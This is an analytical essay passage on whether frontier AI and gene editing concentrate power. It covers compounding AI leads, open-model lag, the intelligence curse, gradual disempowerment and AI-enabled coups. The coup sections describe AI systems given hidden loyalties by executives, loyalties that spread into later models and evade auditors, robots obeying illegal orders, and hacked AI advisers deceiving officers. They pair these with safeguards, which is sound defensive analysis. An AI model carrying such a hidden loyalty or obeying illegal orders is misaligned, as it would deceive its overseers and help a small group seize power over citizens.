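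### Why a lead might compound

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable, and puts the leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, within a few months of one another over the previous two years. She argues that the gap in ability may widen once AI greatly speeds up AI research. Developers would then make far more progress in three months, so a rival three months behind would be much less capable relative to the leader than it would be today.

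MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why research might speed up so much. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. Once the amount of AI work begins to rival the human amount, total research effort should grow much faster, and developers can use some of it to build better AI.

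They illustrate the effect on rivals with two economies on the same accelerating path, one a step ahead. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's at one point and about 150 times as large one step later, even though the follower is never more than one step behind.

A simple growth model shows what this argument depends on. Let x be a developer's AI capability, measured by how much useful research its AI can do, and suppose that

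dx/dt = x¹⁺ᵇ

The left side is the speed at which capability grows. The number b sets how strongly existing capability speeds up further growth. Capability grows by a constant percentage if b is 0, but the percentage rises as the AI improves if b is above 0. Suppose a leader starts at 1.2 and a follower at 1.0, a lead of 20%.

With b = 0, both developers multiply their capability by the same amount in any period, so the lead stays at 20% forever. With b = 1, the solution is

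x = x₀ ÷ (1 − x₀t)

where x₀ is the starting value and t is time in arbitrary units. The lead now grows:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

The follower reaches every level one-sixth of a time unit after the leader. Observers who measured the gap only in months would therefore see no change while the leader went from 20% more capable than the follower to six times as capable. So a steady lag between real developers is not evidence against compounding.

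The value of b is the main uncertainty. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves at finding them, b is negative and the lead shrinks. If b = −1, both developers add the same amount in each period, and by time 0.8 the leader is only 11% ahead. By Denain and Wu's figures, most of OpenAI's research compute went on experiments and other preparation. A company with unlimited AI researchers might therefore still have to wait for enough chips to test their ideas, which is one reason for caution about a high value of b.

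The model also assumes that both developers have the same resources, that no shortage of chips, electricity or data slows either of them, and that no government intervenes. With b = 1, the leader's capability becomes infinite at time 0.83, which is impossible, so some limit must apply before then.

The model's most important assumption is that the follower copies nothing from the leader. Suppose that at time 0.5 the follower learns enough from the leader to close half the gap, rising from 2 to 2.5, and then copies nothing more. By time 0.8 it has reached 10 instead of 5, and the leader is three times as capable as the follower instead of six times. If the follower could copy repeatedly, the lead might never become large.

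Cotra describes two ways a company with a very large lead in AI might gain power over the government. People would increasingly need AI to protect themselves from other AI, for example to repair software before attackers exploit its flaws, so the police and the army would have to rely on the leading company's product. If the company trained its AI to be loyal to its chief executive, the government would in effect have the company's agents throughout its ranks. The company could instead keep its AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

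A reader named Linch commented on Cotra's essay that governments were much more likely to partly or fully nationalise AI companies. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that plausible, and it weakens the idea that a company could overtake a state that was paying attention. It is weaker evidence that control would spread, because nationalisation would give the same technology to a few officials.

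Cotra considers trying to keep several companies evenly matched, but thinks a closer race would leave less time for safety work and that nobody could arrange it precisely. She is more interested in two rules, both of which an outside body would have to enforce through compliance checks. One would make companies sell any model they use internally. The other would make them train models to obey the law instead of the company, with safeguards against secret changes. The first rule would directly undermine the assumption about copying, because rivals could use the leader's best model in their own research, though a company could set a price few could afford.

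### How quickly others catch up

Open-weight models allow a direct measurement of diffusion. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a broad index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

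This lag rises and falls as companies release models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. Earlier, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists average lags of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. On these measures, open models have kept pace but have not closed the gap.

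The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The longer lag may be more realistic, because developers may be training their models, deliberately or by accident, on questions that resemble the public ones.

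Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open model six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months for slightly earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's figures put open models further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, while CAISI's suggest the opposite.

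All these figures measure the lag from the day a closed model went on sale. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for six months before selling it, and an open model matches it three months after the sale begins, the real lag is nine months.

Whether three months is a long time depends on the speed of progress. Suppose capability doubles every D months and a follower is L months behind. The leader has doubled its capability L/D times since it was where the follower is now, so

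leader ÷ follower = 2^(L/D)

| Doubling time | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |

A three-month lag matters little if capability doubles every year, but if capability doubles every month, the follower has only an eighth of the leader's capability. This calculation only makes sense for a quantity that can meaningfully double, such as the amount of research an AI can do in a day, and not for benchmark scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, but that does not mean Kimi is 92% as capable.

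If the AI that speeds up the leader's research also helps followers copy that research, the lag L may fall along with the doubling time D. A one-month lag with a one-month doubling time gives the same ratio, 2, as when both are three months. The leader pulls away only if progress speeds up more than copying does.

### Distillation and its limits

Followers catch up partly because learning what works is cheaper than discovering it. According to Denain and Wu, ideas spread through publications and rumours, competitors can study how a model behaves, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps.

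The most disputed method is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer gets examples of good work without paying for the experiments behind them. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude this way. They give much less weight to the fact that one of Z.ai's models often identifies itself as Claude, since it could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web.

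If Chinese developers depended on distillation, American companies could widen their lead by blocking it. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports that Moonshot attributes the jump in Kimi K3's performance to its own innovations in model design. 佘 also argues that K3.1 Pro shows Chinese progress is not all distillation, because Moonshot improved the model after American companies had strengthened their defences. This shows at most that the defences did not stop progress within a few months, since Moonshot could have collected outputs earlier and the defences may not block all distillation.

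A more basic limit on distillation is that a developer cannot collect answers from a model it cannot use. When a company keeps its best model internal, rivals can neither distil it nor study its behaviour. The decision to sell or withhold a model therefore affects how much others can copy, which is the most important assumption in the growth model.

Open-weight models also depend on a few companies. Somebody must pay to train a model that others can run for free, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If Moonshot and Z.ai decided they could no longer afford to give away their best models, users would keep the ones they had already downloaded, but open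 models would fall further behind the frontier.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known case against expecting AI to shift power suddenly. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected AI's effects to be large but to unfold over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic model still has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and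 Kapoor also distinguished capability from power, by which they meant the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, a company could have a much more capable model than its rivals without gaining much power, because other people would still control most of the resources and institutions it needed.

In a follow-up in September 2025, they explained that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. That November they published a list of points they shared with Daniel Kokotajlo and others behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research escapes human control within a few years. Both sides accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a system that could do roughly everything people can, and that such a system, if it came soon, would not be normal. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself inside one company,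 would be bad and that governments should watch for it.

These replies narrow the dispute with Cotra. Narayanan and Kapoor argue strongly against inferring political power directly from a benchmark score. Their argument about adoption is weaker where a developer uses AI in its own research, because the company can reorganise its own work in weeks without waiting for hospitals, schools or regulators to change.

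Some harmful uses need little adoption either. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. An attacker can use that ability at once, while users have to wait for a software company to distribute the fix. In this case capability turned into power quickly without favouring a few, because an open-weight model gave the ability to many people.

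### Where frontier AI fits

Training a frontier model belongs in the "required, internal" cell of Winner's table because somebody must assemble enormous amounts of compute and money and direct their use. As with Engels's cotton mill, the need for direction does not determine who directs or whom they answer to. Belfield proposed that the United States, its allies and companies form a partnership to carry out frontier training runs. Such a body could own the same chips as a private company while answering to several elected governments.

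Belfield's argument that AI favours concentration depends on compute remaining important. He accepted that the argument would weaken if larger models stopped bringing reliable gains, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to train frontier models across many scattered sites. Because better engineering could remove AI's need for concentrated compute, that need is less inherent than the atom bomb's need for a chain of command.

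The evidence suggests that frontier AI is strongly compatible with control by a few in the wider society, because compute is expensive and five American companies already own well over half of it. But people outside those companies can run models that were at the public frontier a few months ago. Frontier AI would require concentrated control only if a lead compounded, rivals could not copy it, and the leader could turn its capability into power before anyone stopped it. Cotra makes a serious case that all of this could happen, but present evidence does not show that it must.

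### From a laboratory edit to an approved product

Basic gene editing, by contrast, is cheap. A laboratory that already has incubators, microscopes and trained staff can often spend a few hundred dollars on the guide and Cas9 for a simple edit and finish in weeks. One American company has sold a kit for editing bacteria at home for less than $200. Many suppliers make the materials, and the work needs no special chain of command. Laboratory editing therefore suits control by many separate groups, and it belongs with solar power in Winner's table, as "strongly compatible, external".

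A treatment costs far more to develop because developers must make it to a medical standard and show that it is safe and works in people. They may then follow patients for 15 years, because a harmful edit could cause cancer long afterwards. In 2023 Michael Sabatini and Michael Chalmers estimated that bringing a new cell or gene therapy to market costs about $1.9 billion on average, including the cost of failures.

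Those costs push control towards large companies. CRISPR Therapeutics and Vertex had shared the work and profits of Casgevy equally. In 2021 Vertex paid CRISPR Therapeutics $900 million to take the lead and raise its share of the profits to 60%. CRISPR Therapeutics had the scientific expertise and patent rights but lacked Vertex's money and experience to manufacture the treatment and sell it around the world.

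A high standard of safety requires an organisation that can test carefully, keep records and stop when something goes wrong, so approved treatments belong partly in the "required, internal" cell. That organisation does not have to be a large drug company. A team of doctors, universities and suppliers made KJ Muldoon's personalised treatment in about six months.

Hospital Clínic in Barcelona offers better evidence that such an arrangement can last. It developed its own cancer therapy, in which staff collect a patient's immune cells, alter them genetically and return them. The therapy uses a virus rather than CRISPR to add a gene, but the manufacturing problem is similar to Casgevy's. Spain's regulator authorised the hospital to make it in 2021, and the price was about €90,000, well under half that of commercial equivalents. Public hospitals could not easily do this for every disease, because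 they would need money to cover trials and failures, but a government could choose to provide it.

Where regulation is light, even a small company can bring an edited crop to market. Sanatech Seed, a Japanese start-up working with the University of Tsukuba, began distributing an edited tomato in 2021. The American company Calyxt began selling oil from an edited soybean in 2019, but it struggled commercially and merged with a competitor in 2023. A useful edit earns little unless a company can put it into high-yielding varieties and sell the seed widely, and the biggest seed companies already own many of the best varieties and the sales networks.

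A concentrated seed industry can produce gene-edited crops, but so can small breeders where regulation is light and they can afford the licences. No stage of production requires control by only a few.

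## How could control of AI weaken the checks on rulers and executives?

OpenAI's board backed down in 2023 because the company could not operate without its employees. Rulers likewise depend on soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, any of whom can refuse, work slowly or leave. If AI could do these people's jobs, their refusal would matter much less.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments' dependence on their citizens' cooperation may do more than elections to make states serve their citizens. Democracies collect most of their taxes through voluntary compliance, and dictatorships need people to staff their police. If a government harms too many of its soldiers' families, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do.

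### The people a ruler cannot do without

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out in 2003, describes this dependence by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy the coalition may be about half the voters, while in a military dictatorship it may be a few dozen generals.

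Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on keeping supporters. The ruler could pay each member of a coalition of 1,000 people $1 million, but each member of a coalition of 10 million only $100. With the larger coalition, the ruler would do better to spend the money on roads or schools that all the members can use. According to the theory, this is why democracies provide more public services.

The theory also explains loyalty. A supporter who defects to a challenger may not get a place in the challenger's coalition. If the challenger picked supporters at random, the chance of a place would be

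chance = W ÷ S

If a ruler relies on a coalition of 1,000 people from a selectorate of a million, a member who defects has a one in a thousand chance of a place in the next ruler's coalition, so defecting is very risky. The chance rises to one in two when the coalition is 10 million out of 20 million voters, and the ruler has to work harder to keep their support.

AI that replaced soldiers and officials would shrink the winning coalition, W, and the ruler could then neglect more of the population. But if the ruler's machines need five engineers and only ten people in the country can do the work, each engineer again has a one-in-two chance of a place in a challenger's coalition and can bargain hard. A small coalition frees a ruler only if its members are easy to replace. Researchers struggle to measure coalition size separately from democracy, so the theory explains incentives better than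 it predicts what a particular ruler will do.

### What oil did to governments

Oil provides a partial test because it gives a government income that few citizens have to work to produce. The resource curse is the claim that such wealth harms a country's economy or politics. Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and found strong evidence that oil makes autocracies last longer. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become a democracy since 1960. An analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil reduced democracy.

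But a country may have both oil and a dictator for unrelated reasons. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no sign that countries became less democratic as their resource wealth grew.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with at least $100 of oil income per person became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries below that threshold became democratic at more than twice the rate of those above it, and at five times the rate when the threshold was $500.

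Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments in most oil-exporting developing countries took over the assets of foreign oil companies. A handful of those companies had previously kept most of the profits. Once governments received the money, rulers could use it to cut taxes and reward supporters.

This resolves much of the dispute, but the timing does not prove that nationalisation was the cause. Oil prices also soared in the 1970s, and many of the richest oil states are in the Middle East and North Africa, where other conditions may have favoured autocracy. Reverse causation is a less serious worry because, as Ross points out, autocracy and conflict discourage companies from looking for oil, which would hide a resource curse rather than create a false one. The evidence from existing democracies is mixed, and some studies find that oil makes them more stable.

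If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of oil depends on who receives the money. A government that taxed a very profitable AI industry could come to resemble an oil state after nationalisation. A country that imported its AI might be worse off, because it would lose income tax as jobs disappeared, and the profits would go to companies abroad.

### When a state no longer needs workers

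Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the idea to AI that can do almost any job. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff, then to replace managers, and in some cases to run without human employees. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to pay for schools, since educated workers would no longer add much to its revenue.

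To tell whether this is happening, they suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

Countries that live on oil money have fared very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades afterwards. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, and most people there remained in abject poverty.

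Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by how rulers judge the threats to their survival. Other things being equal, they expect oil-rich rulers to keep the money for a small circle. For the intelligence curse to occur, AI would therefore have to both change government revenue and make rulers less afraid of their people, for example by replacing the police officers and soldiers who might side with a crowd. Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, partly because oil never removed that fear and partly because oil runs out.

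Norway avoided the resource curse, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with capable officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

The vote protects people even when they produce little. Retired people do hardly any paid work and no military service, yet pensions are among the largest items of public spending in rich democracies. The comparison with people displaced by AI is imperfect, because retired people worked in the past and younger voters expect to retire themselves. But if AI put most voters out of work, a party that promised them a share of the profits would be hard to beat. The promise might also be cheap to keep. If AI made an economy ten times as large, giving everyone today's average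 income would take only a tenth of it.

Drago and Laine reply that a country that taxed AI to pay its citizens could fall behind countries that did not. How serious this is depends on how much of the new wealth the payments would absorb and how close the rivals are. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also considers AI that concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but calls it a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. For established democracies, that seems more accurate than Drago and Laine's claim that this outcome is the default. Their argument is much stronger for autocracies, where people have no vote to protect them.

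### Losing influence without a plot

In the intelligence curse, the owners of AI and the governments that tax them gain power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process called gradual disempowerment, in which even these owners and governments could lose control. This could happen without anyone planning it and without a sudden leap in what AI can do.

Suppose a ministry starts using AI to draft regulations because AI works faster than officials. Other ministries and rival countries do the same to keep up. The rules become longer and more complex, so legislators need AI to understand them and citizens need AI to challenge them. Each decision may be sensible, and public services may improve. Over time, though, fewer people can explain why a rule exists or get it changed.

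Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence over the economy and culture as well as government, and that each loss would make the others worse. For example, companies that replaced workers with AI would have more money to influence the government, and the workers would have less, so the government might become less likely to protect them. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but no longer direct their institutions. In the severe one, they cannot get even basic necessities.

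*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) extends the argument to war. It predicts that commanders will replace people with faster and cheaper machines for fear that an enemy will do so first. It proposes that each country insist that its enemies keep humans in control of their weapons, because human soldiers can disobey. Such an agreement would be hard to verify, since a country might be able to remove human control with a software update.

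*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these accounts assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. But chip factories and data centres need stable institutions, so a society in serious decline might be unable to maintain them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not prove that disempowerment would be permanent, so anyone who predicts this must also explain why the available ways of correcting the problem would fail.

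Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken several of these corrections at once. Strikes lose their force when nobody needs the strikers' work, and better surveillance makes protest harder, as the research on facial recognition in China suggests. Their argument is less convincing for elections, because voters who cannot follow a complicated law can still notice that their lives have got worse and vote the government out. For that to work, the winners must be able to change what the AI systems do.

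Some evidence suggests that a milder version has begun. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares government AI systems across types of regime and finds that those in democracies also have features that help authoritarian rule, such as merged databases, overreliance on automation and gaps in oversight. The systems need not be accurate or advanced to do this. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts something they rely on, even if no AI gains control of anything. These papers make it plausible that AI can reduce accountability now, but they do not show that the loss would become permanent.

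### Coups with few human supporters

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They considered AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. They thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five to ten years, and that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies were most likely to misuse it.

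The most visible danger is AI that is openly loyal to one person. Davidson and his co-authors imagine a country that rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority. If he later gives an illegal order, some of the robots may carry it out, where human soldiers might have refused.

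A hidden loyalty would be harder to notice than an open one, because the AI would appear to serve the army or the government while working for somebody else. The person most likely to arrange this is a senior executive at an AI company. Developers who used such an AI to help build later models might spread the loyalty without knowing it. In 2025 a developer would have struggled to hide a loyalty in a prominent model without colleagues finding out. Davidson and his co-authors worry that fewer people will be able to find out once AI does most of the work of building AI.

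Even if the army used no AI, a few people might keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan a campaign against the courts, break into military systems or design weapons that nobody else knows about. Building a private army today takes many workers and a long time, so others would notice. With automated design and manufacture, a small group might do it quickly and in secret.

Company executives would face weaker checks too. If AI did the research, a chief executive would no longer have to fear a walkout, and there would be fewer employees to report wrongdoing.

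### Why fewer participants make a plot safer

A simple calculation shows why replacing people matters. Suppose that a plot needs N participants, that each of them refuses or leaks with a probability of 2%, and that one refusal or leak is enough to end it. If each person decides independently, the plot survives with probability

0.98ᴺ

The chance that everyone stays loyal is about 13% for 100 participants and about 82% for ten. Each person is just as likely to be loyal in both cases, but the larger group has many more people who might not be.

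In a real coup, however, people's decisions depend on one another. For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and conducted 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers can't easily tell who is winning, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Plotters therefore try to persuade everyone that the coup has already succeeded, often by seizing the main radio station, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

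The Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how much these beliefs matter. According to Singh's book, as summarized in Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. But Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed.

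Shared beliefs change the arithmetic. Suppose that in half of all plots everyone expects success and nobody refuses, while in the other half each participant refuses with a probability of 4%. The average is still 2%, but the chance of survival is now

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.96ᴺ

A plot with 100 participants survives about 51% of the time, and one with ten about 83%. Having fewer participants still helps the plotters, but much less than in the first calculation.

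If all copies of an AI model respond to an order in the same way, 100 copies count as one participant in a coup plot. If the model has a 2% chance of refusing, the plot has a 98% chance of surviving. The same uniformity could stop a coup, because if the model reliably refused illegal orders, every copy would refuse. The developers' decisions about whom the model obeys would then matter more than the number of machines.

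AI could also affect what human officers believe. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell the officers that the coup has broad support. Such an adviser would be more useful to plotters than a television station was to the Turkish officers who tried to seize power in 2016. Those officers announced on air that they had succeeded, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan answered them by phone, and angry crowds surrounded their tanks.

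Orbach uses the Turkish case to criticise Singh for dismissing the influence of civilians. He also points out that seven of the eight coup attempts Singh studied closely took place in Ghana. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers occupied much of central Tokyo and seemed to be gaining support until the emperor ordered the army to put down the rebellion, after which no one important could support them. What people believed about legitimate authority helped determine which side they expected to win.

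### Would the existing checks hold?

Plotters would need AI to replace fewer people to seize power than to govern. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to take a capital when other forces stayed out of the way, so even a partly automated army could be dangerous. Governing a country takes many more people, who collect taxes, run power stations and repair the machines. Unless AI could do most of this work too, these workers could still limit the new rulers' power by striking or refusing to cooperate.

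Armed forces may also be slow to give up human control. Davidson and his co-authors note that military AI in 2025 followed instructions while human operators remained responsible for obeying the law. They expect competition between countries to weaken this caution. The Pentagon's campaign to make Anthropic drop its ban on autonomous weapons suggests that governments will resist suppliers' limits.

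If rivals had equally good AI, they could block some routes to power but not others. Plotters who hoped to hack an army or secretly build a better one would need a large lead in AI, which they might get if their progress compounded and others could not copy it. If several companies and agencies had similar models, they could find the security flaws first or detect the weapons. But a president whose army consists of machines loyal to him would not need this lead, and having equally good models would not help his opponents much.

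On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Citizens gathered outside, many soldiers acted slowly or half-heartedly, and lawmakers got in and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. The legislature and the court had the legal authority to stop him, but soldiers who followed their orders eagerly might have prevented the vote. Using machines that carry out orders without hesitation would have removed the protection that the soldiers' reluctance provided.

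Courts also rely on people in the executive branch to carry out their rulings. In the United States, the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. If AI did the work of these people, a ruling that an order is illegal would matter only if the AI obeyed the court over the president.

Federalism creates another obstacle, because someone who seized the federal government would still face fifty state governments. States and local governments run elections and employ most of the country's police. Governors command their own National Guard units, although a president can take command of them in some circumstances. This division would offer less protection if every state bought its AI from the same company, since a hidden loyalty or security flaw in one model could then affect all of them.

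### Safeguards and the steps they would block

Forethought pairs its proposed safeguards with particular routes to a coup. The main ones are:

| Step towards seizing power | Safeguard | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A leader orders autonomous forces to act illegally | Laws limiting which orders AI may obey, training to refuse illegal ones, and a command structure in which no one person controls enough machines | Officials may disagree about what is legal |
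| Someone gives an AI system a hidden loyalty | Independent audits of models and their training data; several suppliers of military AI | Auditors may have weaker AI than the developer |
| Plotters hack the army's machines | Early use of the best hacking AI to find and repair flaws in critical systems | The people doing the repairs could exploit the flaws |
| A company or official secretly builds weapons | Supervision of weapons research, and of factories that could switch to making weapons | Ordinary robots may be easy to convert |
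| A few people keep the best AI for themselves | Shared access for employees, auditors, legislators and opposition parties | Some capabilities are dangerous to share |
| A government uses AI against its opponents | A ban on partisan use, with supervision from outside the ruling party | The ruling party may choose the supervisors |

Legal limits are hardest to apply in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court each claim the law is on their side. Davidson and his co-authors tentatively suggest a simpler rule, under which autonomous weapons could never fire on a country's own citizens and only human soldiers could deal with an insurrection. An AI could follow this rule without settling a constitutional dispute, but it would still have to tell citizens from foreign invaders, so Davidson's team recommends testing the rule in many unusual situations. They also propose an off-switch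 under human control that works even if the AI does not cooperate.

Using several suppliers of military AI lowers the risk that every system has a hidden loyalty, but raises the risk that at least one does. Suppose a country has three suppliers, and each has an independent 10% chance of containing a hidden loyalty. The chance that all three do is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one does is about 27%. Several suppliers are therefore safer than one only if none of them provides enough machines for a coup. The suppliers must also be separate, because if all three used the same company's model to design their systems, one hidden loyalty could reach all of them.

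Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview was similar to the safeguard against hacking, because it let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software. This gave defenders a head start, but a private company decided which organisations received it.

A leader who wants more power can try to remove any of these safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors argue that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent some attempts. They also say that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic weakens that second argument and strengthens the case for writing the limits in those terms into law.

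Leaders could also use the safeguards in a struggle for power. A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a post presenting the report, suggested on the forum LessWrong that leaders could cite the fear of a coup to install their allies at AI companies. Auditors chosen by several branches of government and by opposition parties would reduce this danger, though they might take longer to agree.

Another reply to *AI-enabled coups*, on the Alignment Forum, discusses a possible conflict between preventing coups and preventing AI itself from taking over. Suppose someone thinks a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A measure that cut the risk of a coup by five percentage points but raised the risk of an AI takeover by one point would then do more harm than good, because the five-point cut would only be equivalent to cutting the risk of an AI takeover by half a point. Audits probably reduce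 both risks, because an auditor who looks for hidden loyalties may also find goals that nobody intended.

Most of these measures would do little against the slower routes, in which nobody gives an illegal order. Drago and Laine recommend building AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them, putting AI under the control of individual users, and strengthening democratic institutions. They also want better defences against AI catastrophes, partly because fear of a catastrophe could lead governments to centralise control. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have and protecting it, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Norway built its institutions while the government still depended on its people's work and taxes. A country that waited until AI supplied most of its revenue would have to build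 such institutions after its citizens had lost much of their bargaining power.

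## Could control of gene editing create new inequalities of power?

AI could let rulers do without people whose cooperation they now need. Political fears about gene editing, by contrast, mostly concern people who would have had little say anyway: families who cannot afford it, children not yet born, and villagers who live where someone releases altered mosquitoes.

### Buying a biological advantage

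In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the molecular biologist Lee Silver imagined the United States in 2350. About a tenth of Americans, the "GenRich", carry artificial genes that their families have bought and improved over generations, and they run the economy, the media and science. Everyone else, the "Naturals", does low-paid work. The two groups seldom marry, and eventually they can no longer have children together. In Silver's story, this division arises because parents spend money on their children, as they already do on schools, without any government planning it.

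In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that democracies grant equal rights because people believe everyone shares a human nature beneath differences of wealth, race and talent. He feared that if some families paid to alter that nature genetically, they might claim greater rights, and everyone else might stop accepting the political system. He wanted governments to allow gene editing against disease but restrict enhancement, which means improving traits in healthy people.

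The American philosophers Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler took the danger seriously in *From Chance to Choice* (2000) but rejected a general ban. People's opportunities already depend on genes they did not choose, and a just society tries to make up for some of that bad luck. If a genetic treatment reliably prevented disease, fairness might require the public to pay for it. If an enhancement helps people only by giving them an advantage over others, a government could restrict it. Extra height, for example, gives nobody an advantage if every child grows five centimetres taller, whereas resistance to disease remains valuable even when everyone has it.

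The price of editing may matter less than Silver assumed. Approved gene-editing therapies cost millions of dollars per patient, but editing an embryo takes only an injection in a laboratory dish. The biotech entrepreneur Lucas Harrington estimated in 2024 that this could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Parents would also need in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which accounted for 2.6% of American births in 2023. A public health service could plausibly pay for both for many families if it chose to. The fear of a genetic upper class therefore depends heavily on how large an advantage the edits could give.

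### What ten edits might do

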